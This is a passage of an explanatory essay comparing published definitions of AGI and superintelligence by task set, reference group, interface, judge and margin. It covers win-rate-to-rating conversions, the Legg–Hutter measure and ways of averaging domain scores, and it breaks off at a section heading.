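# How definitions of superintelligence treat capability, interface and the judging of success

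## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system about as capable as a human over a broad range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than humans at virtually all tasks of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) does not count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligences, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

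Agreement does not go much further. The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first person recorded using the term "AGI", in 1997, according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*. His article was about nanotechnology and national security, and AI researchers overlooked it. The term spread after 2002, when Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 of a system that tackles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet Altman's description and still fall well short of the charter's. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain that executives, researchers and activists discuss AGI without agreeing on what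 it is, and they doubt that humans are general enough to serve as the model.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition as a premise in his argument for an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than any person could, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument works only if machine design is among the activities at which the machine surpasses people. A machine that far surpassed everyone at law, medicine and poetry but was a mediocre engineer would not set off the explosion in this way.

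Good never lists the intellectual activities. He expects the machine to translate languages and perhaps to write "fine prose and poetry at high speed", but doesn't say who would judge the quality of the writing. He compares the machine with a single person without specifying that person's time or equipment, while the machine may have the help of a large electronic computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation. He predicts that the machine would need to be very good at ordinary language, so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor, but he doesn't make this part of the definition. He also doesn't quantify "far". The definition leaves open what counts as one machine, and Good (1962) had already remarked that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

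Good recognised that a win can be a misleading sign of skill. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he considered "a hollow victory". He preferred a version of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces before play, so that memorised openings are no use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence in several ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. The best-known definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted by AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles). In a Gresham College lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks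 (2019) quotes another, in which superintelligences outperform "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains", and adds that Bostrom concedes this one is vague.

"Practically every field" has become "many" domains in the wording that Wilks quotes. The 1998 definition makes the comparison with the best brains, while the 2014 sentence says only "humans", which could mean typical people or the leading specialist in each field. If it means typical people, a system that does much better than an ordinary adult at nearly everything but never matches a specialist would be a superintelligence under the 2014 sentence, yet fall far short of the 1998 definition.

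Bostrom's early paper is clearer about what kind of thing can qualify as a superintelligence. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he denies that they are intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues use such groups as the standard of comparison. Their ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts, and as a minimum they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine much smarter than the best individual in every field would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition but could still fall short of theirs.

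The word "exceeds" is also ambiguous. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what humans do but faster, from collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller intellects, and quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The notes also give the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Nobody has a clear idea of what a tenfold increase in quality would be.

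### Five choices

Good's and Bostrom's definitions have gaps in five places: the tasks, the humans, the channels of communication, the person or procedure that decides who did better, and the size of the lead. This is one possible division, meant for comparing definitions. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind want researchers to quantify performance, generality and autonomy, which are attributes of the system, whereas these five choices concern the comparison between the system and humans. Where a definition leaves one of them open, two careful people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* has examples of how writers have settled each choice or failed to.

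The task set is the set of tasks on which a system must match or outperform humans to meet a definition. In OpenAI's charter, it is most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans cannot. Applying their definition requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

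The reference group is the people a system is compared with, including the time and tools they have. Good compared machines with any person, however clever. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, surveying AI experts in 2014, asked about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human". AISafety.info describes a proposal by Richard Ngo to grade systems by how long their tasks take a person, so that a "1-second-AGI" recognises objects in an image and a "1-month-AGI" develops new apps. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), the Cambridge research centre CHIA's notice of an article in *Science*, reports some researchers' view that people should stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human. That may be good advice for measuring progress, but a definition of "superintelligence" still needs a comparison.

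The interface is the set of channels through which a system receives information and acts. Few definitions mention it, but Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, specifies one for the "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. That system has text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Genewein and colleagues expect interfaces to matter greatly but leave them out of their discussion.

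The judge is whoever or whatever decides if a result is good, such as a person, a test program, a proof checker or another model. Nils Nilsson's "employment test", proposed in 2005, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform. His definition does not specify who decides what is acceptable, though it is presumably an employer.

The margin is how far the system must outperform humans. Alan Turing gave a figure in 1947, when he said that his planned computer would do any job of a human computer, a person who calculates for a living, in one ten-thousandth of the time. Later writers have mostly used adverbs instead of figures. *Superintelligent*, an online reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, last updated in 2016, distinguishes two grades, weaker and stronger. A weakly superhuman system is better than all humans most of the time and better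 than most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman one is better than all humans "by a significant margin".

### The Strong Turing Test

Julian Schrittwieser's "Strong Turing Test" is a short definition that makes all five choices. Schrittwieser, a researcher who worked on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, published it on his blog in February 2024. It modifies the game in Turing (1950), in which an interrogator who "cannot demand practical demonstrations" tries to tell a machine from a person. Schrittwieser objects that a machine may pass as human and still be unable to help with any task. Imitation also fails as a standard for systems much smarter than humans because, as AISafety.info points out, such a system could reveal that it is a machine.

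In the modified game, an investigator sends messages that may contain text, images, video and audio. The investigator sees replies from the system and from humans and picks the better one. The system counts as AGI if it wins half the time, and as ASI if it wins 95% of the time against any set of humans.

| Definition | Task set | Reference group | Interface | Judge | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
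| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | any person, however clever | not given | not given | "far" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | humans | not given | not given | "greatly" |
| Amodei, 2024 | most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winners | text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet | not given | "smarter", and roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | virtually all tasks of human interest | large groups of experts | not given | not given | above the group's best, in perhaps a tenth of the time |
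| Strong Turing Test (ASI), 2024 | anything that fits in a message | any set of humans | text, images, video, audio | the investigator | 95% win rate |

The judge is missing from every row but the last.

"Any set of humans" is a strict condition because it lets a sceptic choose which humans the system is compared with. A single panel of specialists that holds the system to 90% refutes the claim of ASI, but beating many panels only makes the claim more likely. The 50% threshold for AGI is softer, because how hard it is to reach depends on who the humans are. Winning half the comparisons against randomly picked adults is much easier than winning half against a physician on medical questions and a structural engineer on bridges.

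### From win rates to rating points

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers the system's result, counting each tie as half a win. A system with 120 wins, 30 ties and 50 losses in 200 comparisons has a win rate of (120 + 15)/200, or 67.5%.

Statisticians often turn win rates into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single positive strength, s. The probability that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength:

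P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds of a win are then the ratio of the two strengths. The Elo system, familiar from chess, puts the same model on a logarithmic scale by setting a competitor's rating at 400 × log10(s), plus a constant that is the same for everyone. For a win rate w, the difference between two ratings is therefore:

gap = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w))

At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, so the logarithm and the gap are both zero. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, log10(19) is about 1.279, and the gap is about 512 points.

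| Win rate | Odds | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 512 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1,200 |

Converting win rates to ratings is useful because win rates bunch up near 100% and ratings do not. An increase from 95% to 99% looks small but is worth 286 points, more than an increase from 50% to 80%. Rating gaps can also be added together. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, A is rated about 1,023 points above C, and the model predicts that A wins 99.7% of their meetings.

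High win rates are hard to estimate precisely, however. If a system wins 95 of 100 comparisons, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its win rate runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, or from about 360 to about 660 points. Showing that a system has just crossed the ASI line therefore takes far more than a hundred comparisons.

The model also gives each competitor a single number, which is not enough to describe a system with a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A system that wins 95% of the time on every kind of question has the same overall win rate as one that always wins on nineteen kinds out of twenty and never wins on the twentieth, if each kind comes up equally often. The second system might meet Bostrom's definition, which says "virtually all domains", but it would not meet Good's, which says "all".

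Easy questions cause a different problem. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence cannot beat a human who plays tic-tac-toe correctly, so his definition accepts optimal play as an alternative to outperforming humans. The Strong Turing Test has no such clause. If the investigator asks for seven times eight, a competent human and a perfect machine tie, and each gets half a point. If a fraction t of the messages are of this kind, the best possible win rate is 1 − t/2, so no system can reach 95% when t is more than a tenth. Such questions also raise a weak system's score, so a pocket calculator would reach the 50% threshold on a test made up entirely of arithmetic. Whether a system reaches either threshold therefore depends on which messages the investigator sends, and the definition needs a rule for choosing them, or at least an investigator who is trying to find differences between the human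 and the machine.

### The message and the investigator

Schrittwieser's test can only measure what a system can send in a message. In a chat with pictures, sound and video, a system can provide a diagnosis, a proof or the drawings for a bridge, but it cannot perform the operation or build the bridge, and it cannot run an experiment unless the investigator carries it out. Amodei's powerful AI could order the materials and direct the work. It is an open question how much weaker a system is if it can only send messages, since it might get the same things done by telling people what to do.

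The investigator also has to recognise the better answer. That is a fair assumption for a recipe or a translation into the investigator's own language. But with a proposed proof of an open conjecture, or a plan for an economy over the next decade, a persuasive wrong answer might well win. If the investigator picks the better reply 80% of the time, even a flawless system would score only 80%, or 241 points, however far ahead of the humans it was.

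## Which tasks count, and how breadth is measured

The widest proposed task set contains every task a computer could present. *Universal Intelligence*, a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, bases a measure of intelligence on this set. Both also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the measure as theoretical background. Most other definitions use only a small part of the set. A smaller set is easier to test, but someone has to choose the tasks and how to combine the results, and different choices can give the same system very different scores.

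### All computable tasks

Legg and Hutter describe an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. A game of chess fits this description, and so does a conversation or a job. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

where

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has seen so far;
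- μ is one environment together with its rewards, so each μ is also a task;
- E is the set of all computable environments, those that a computer program can simulate;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it;
- Υ(π) is the resulting score.

Simple environments count much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

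An agent can score anywhere in that range, and the formula doesn't mark where AGI or ASI begins. Genewein and colleagues find this convenient because they need only a large difference in score between the two, not exact thresholds.

However, nobody can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) means finding the length of the shortest program that computes μ. No general procedure can do this, because it would have to work out which shorter programs ever finish running, and Turing proved that no program can do that for all programs. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

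Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised algorithm may do better on a particular benchmark, although AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set of tasks becomes broader. AIXI is also incomputable, so real systems can approach its score but not reach it.

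Even this measure involves a judgement about which tasks matter most. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every K(μ) by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. The preference for simple environments is a bigger problem for defining superintelligence. A task that depends on the details of English tax law presumably needs a program containing much of that law, so its weight is practically zero. Two agents that differed only in their knowledge of law, medicine and engineering would have almost the same score.

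Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not measure what matters in ours. They suggest restricting the set of tasks to those of "current and future human interest". A hard restriction would drop all other tasks and invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while a soft one would only make those tasks less probable. The restricted set is close to the one in their informal definition of ASI, and it fits what most people mean by superintelligence better than the full set does, but nobody can list the tasks that will interest people in future.

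Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and they cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every problem. But the theorem weights all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter use unequal weights with a finite sum. A finite number of environments therefore carries nearly all the weight, and an agent can concentrate on those. The objection is stronger against a definition that requires a system to excel at everything.

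### Levels without a task list

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists their six levels of performance as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". A system at any level can be narrow or general; AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was at least as good as an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks.

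The two-way classification doesn't define the boundary between narrow and general systems. According to Scientific American, Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to use or how many make a system general, and Morris calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

A simple count of tasks can give odd results. Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with the "Competent" level, which they take to mean median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a list has 100 tasks. System A is slightly better than the median human on 60 of them and useless at the other 40. System B is nearly as good as the best human on 49 and just below the median on 51. A qualifies as AGI and B does not, although B would be more useful for most purposes. If the people who wrote the list split three of B's strong tasks into two tasks each, B is above the median on 52 tasks out of 103 and qualifies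 without having changed.

### Ten domains and their average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does list tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The tasks come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

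| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

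GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% therefore measures a 2025 model and doesn't show how far current systems have got.

The list leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. Earlier ideas of general intelligence included them. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the "coffee test" requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that common definitions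 of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If motor skills and touch were added as two more domains of equal weight, and GPT-5 scored zero on both, its total would fall from 57% to 47.5%.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so even a score of 100%, which might be evidence of AGI, could not be evidence of ASI. A system that outdid every living mathematician would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5.

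Adding up the domains has a further consequence, which is that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, the generalized means. For domain scores s_1 to s_n,

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

M_p is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls down the result, and as p approaches −∞ only the weakest domain counts. To avoid picking one value, Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result the "area under the curve".

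The rule used to measure breadth can greatly change how two systems compare. For example, one hypothetical system might score 100% in nine domains and zero in a tenth, while another scores 60% in all ten.

| Averaging rule | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | All ten at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 90% | 60% |
| p = 0.5 | 81% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 60% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 60% |
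| Area under the curve | about 36% | 60% |

The uneven system is well ahead under the arithmetic mean and has no general intelligence at all under the geometric mean.

Real models' scores fall in the same way. Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the published total. The generalized mean falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. The area under the curve is 24%. GPT-4 has an arithmetic mean of 27% and an area under the curve of 7%.

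Strictly, GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because it scores zero in one domain. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth, which stops the formula from collapsing. The choice of floor has a large effect on the score. For the uneven system in the table, a floor of one millionth would raise the geometric mean from 0% to 25%, and a floor of 1% would raise it to 63%. With a 1% floor, GPT-5's would rise from 16% to about 39%.

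The measured score in a single weak domain can also change the overall score, by an amount that depends on which mean is used. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score in long-term memory storage. With the published scores for the other nine domains, the arithmetic mean rises by three points to 60%, while the geometric mean rises from 0% to 54% and the harmonic mean from 0% to 49%.

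Fourati argues for a stricter average on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and the weakest component of a complex machine often limits the whole machine. This is convincing for tasks that draw on many abilities at once. A system that retains nothing will struggle with a project that lasts for months, however good it is at mathematics. But a translator doesn't need a sense of rhythm, and a score of zero in one domain may not matter for work of that kind.

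The stricter rule is also hard to apply consistently. When Fourati uses a weighted geometric mean inside each domain as well, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%. Its auditory processing score drops from about 60% to nearly zero, because it scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds. An educated adult with no sense of rhythm would also lose most of the marks for auditory processing. If the domains were subdivided enough, many people would probably not count as generally intelligent.

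As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers can lower every model's percentage by adding harder questions, so a match between percentages from different tests may be a coincidence.

### Scales of difficulty

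Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by rating the difficulty of the questions. In one of their examples, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, correctly answered 90.5% of the questions on the benchmark GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. All three benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but none of these percentages is the model's level of ability.

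Their method has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, which make it harder without requiring more ability. They had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five members of the research team.

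They then tested 15 language models on these questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Each model gets a profile of 18 numbers with no overall total, so uneven abilities stay visible.

Zhou and colleagues base their levels, which run from 0 to "5+", on how rare success is among humans. A question's level is the lowest *l* for which a random sample of 10^*l* people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. (Their text says "the highest number", but larger samples only make success more likely, so they must mean the lowest.) If a fraction q of people can answer a question, the chance that a sample of n people includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 95% gives the following ranges.

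| Level | Sample size | Share of people who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

At the hard end of level 5, about one person in 33,000 succeeds. These levels are still approximate. Zhou and colleagues based the tenfold steps partly on how many people complete each stage of education, then applied the same steps to the other scales as a rule of thumb. They leave proper calibration to future work.

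The scales have no upper limit in principle, which makes them better suited to superintelligence than a percentage of human performance, but they don't yet reach that far. The battery contains very few good questions at level 5 or above, and Zhou and colleagues expect to have to extend the scales as AI improves. Some of the models already have estimated abilities above 5, but these estimates are extrapolated from fitted curves that assume a success rate of zero at level 20. This assumption has half of the total weight in the fit.

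Human success rates can also define the levels only up to a point. Level 10 would require a sample of ten billion people, more than are alive. A question that no living person can answer has no level under this rule, and those questions matter most for ASI. Zhou and colleagues intend a question at level 6 to be twice as demanding as one at level 3. That might provide a way to assign levels to questions no one can answer, but they have not tried it.

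The scales predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. When given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program identified which was which about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On benchmarks absent from the program's training data, it did so 75% of the time. This suggests that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard for these models, though much remains unexplained.

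Their results also show a risk in assembling a task set from existing tests, because none of the benchmarks they analysed measured exactly the abilities its designers claimed. For example, the questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning differed mostly in how much knowledge they required. The 18 scales themselves cover only text and leave out navigation, vision and robotics.

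Zhou and colleagues, unlike Fourati, do not assume that abilities are connected in machines as they are in people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but there is less agreement about whether this holds for language models. Zhou and colleagues cite one analysis of benchmark results that found three underlying factors and another that found a single general factor. If there is only one factor, a short list of tasks may be enough to estimate a model's breadth. If there are several independent factors, a strong result in mathematics would be a poor guide to a model's other abilities.

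### Speed of learning

A rival group of definitions measures how efficiently a system learns. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knows at the start, how much experience it gets and how different the new tasks are from that experience. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other a hundred million. They would score the same on a test of performance, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, if both started with the same knowledge.

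Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they measure by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

They make three main objections to the alternatives. They argue against OpenAI's definition that performance is impossible to assess fully, because the set of possible skills is endless and so testers would have to keep adding benchmarks. They reject Morris and colleagues' definition because they consider broad mastery unachievable with finite resources. They object to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because they call it inconsistent to describe a system as general for matching humans, who are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player,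 loses to an ordinary chess program. They raise the same objection against Chollet, though they share his emphasis on learning.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly because their minds are still changing, but they are poor at long-term planning for the same reason.

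Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that humans are not general, saying it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

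Both claims may be true, since one is about unlimited resources and the other about limited ones. The limited case is more relevant to a definition of AGI or ASI. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop could run any program, including any learning program, so Hassabis's standard would do little to distinguish a person from a laptop. But Goldfeder and colleagues object mainly to the word "general". Someone could accept their whole objection, stop using the word, and still want to know whether a system matches an educated adult in ten domains.

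Their own measure still requires a tester to choose tasks and combine the results. Suppose system A learns one skill in 1 hour and another in 100 hours, while system B takes 10 hours for each. A is about five times slower than B by the arithmetic mean of the learning times, equally fast by the geometric mean, and about five times faster by the harmonic mean. The tester must also set a performance standard for when a system has "learned" a skill.

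Specialisation is a weaker argument against breadth if one system can combine many specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system which folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either, unless it contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. A good enough collection of specialists working together like this would pass any test of breadth applied from outside.

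A measure can also account for both learning and performance. The Legg–Hutter score adds up reward over an agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning, although Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over adaptability. If an environment lasts 1,000 steps and gives one point for each step after the agent has mastered it, an agent that needs 100 steps to learn collects 900 points and one that needs 500 collects 500. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm, not with a trained model.

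Hendrycks and colleagues also include learning, in the domain of long-term memory storage. GPT-5 scored zero in that domain, which lowers its total score by 10 points out of 100. A definition based on learning speed would give that zero far more weight.

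## Which humans are the comparison, and how large the margin must be

A list of tasks doesn't set a standard of performance. Most definitions set one by comparing the system with average adults, specialists or everyone on Earth working together. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that there is no single "human level" because people differ enormously in their ability to do any given kind of mental work. To label weaker and stronger systems, it still compares them with average people, experts and the combined expertise of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model for forecasting AI progress, includes a milestone based on the top experts in each field.

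Six reference groups are in common use, and each makes the standard harder to meet than the one above it.

| Reference group | A definition that uses it | What this group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | ordinary ability at most cognitive tasks |
| Well-educated adult | AGI, in Hendrycks and colleagues | schooling that many adults lack |
| Expert in each field | "expert-competitive" AI, in Keep the Future Human | professional training in many fields at once |
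| Best human in each field | "top-human-expert-dominating AI", in AI Futures Project | rare talent |
| Large organisation | ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | division of labour and far more working time |
| Humanity | superintelligence, in Keep the Future Human | all human expertise combined |

### All adults or only skilled ones

Morris and colleagues attach percentiles to their levels. "Competent" is the 50th, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes these as percentiles of skilled adults. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) restates the levels as shares of "people" and doesn't mention skill.

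The choice of comparison group makes a large difference for any specialised task. Suppose one adult in 200 can read an electrocardiogram and everyone else guesses. A program that is better than guessing but worse than all of these readers outperforms 99.5% of adults. It would rank as a Virtuoso among adults in general but below Competent among skilled adults.

Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with the Competent level, but it is unclear which of these medians they mean. If they mean the median of all adults, a system needs only a little knowledge to reach that level on most professional tasks, because the median adult can't do them at all. The choice of median makes little difference for tasks that nearly everyone practises, such as following a conversation.

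### A standard that no single person meets

A comparison with the expert in each field combines many people into one imaginary person. If abilities in ten fields were independent of one another, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Only one in ten billion would be in the top tenth in all ten, and fewer than ten billion people are alive today. Real abilities are correlated, so such people are more common than this, but a career is too short for expert training in ten fields.

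Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, use this point against demanding definitions of AGI. If AGI has to match a composite expert in everything, no human has general intelligence either. They would rather judge machines as we judge people, from evidence that becomes gradually more demanding. An account by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes three tiers:

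- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and that AGI doesn't require the third.

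Their argument is a good one against any definition of a human level that no human meets, but it has no force against a definition of ASI, which no human is supposed to meet. Keep the Future Human still requires "full" AGI to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. The essay acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence, but argues that a large collection of top experts would have it if combined. The combined standard also matters in practice, because a firm that uses one system for its legal work, engineering and accounts is comparing it with three departments, even though no employee could do all three jobs.

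The expert tier is also something of a composite, since hardly anyone both has an olympiad gold medal and can solve PhD-level problems in several subjects. Chen and colleagues can reply that these results are evidence of general intelligence rather than conditions for it, as a person without a medal can still be intelligent. The disagreement is then about how much the evidence proves.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus criticize the comment on these grounds in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests. A system trained on a benchmark or on similar material may do much worse on slightly different problems.

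They also argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same final classification as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

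This is a serious objection to treating an exam result as equally informative about a person and a machine. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do much that the exam doesn't test, but we can't assume this of a language model. But the objection doesn't show that the composite expert is the right comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that language models depend on people to set tasks and check results, which is true of most employees as well. Their remarks about difficulty with long tasks concern the models available when they wrote, and will probably become outdated sooner than their argument about evidence.

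*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a set of intertwined abilities rather than one thing. The answer to the comment's title question may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Twenty thousand experts for ten years

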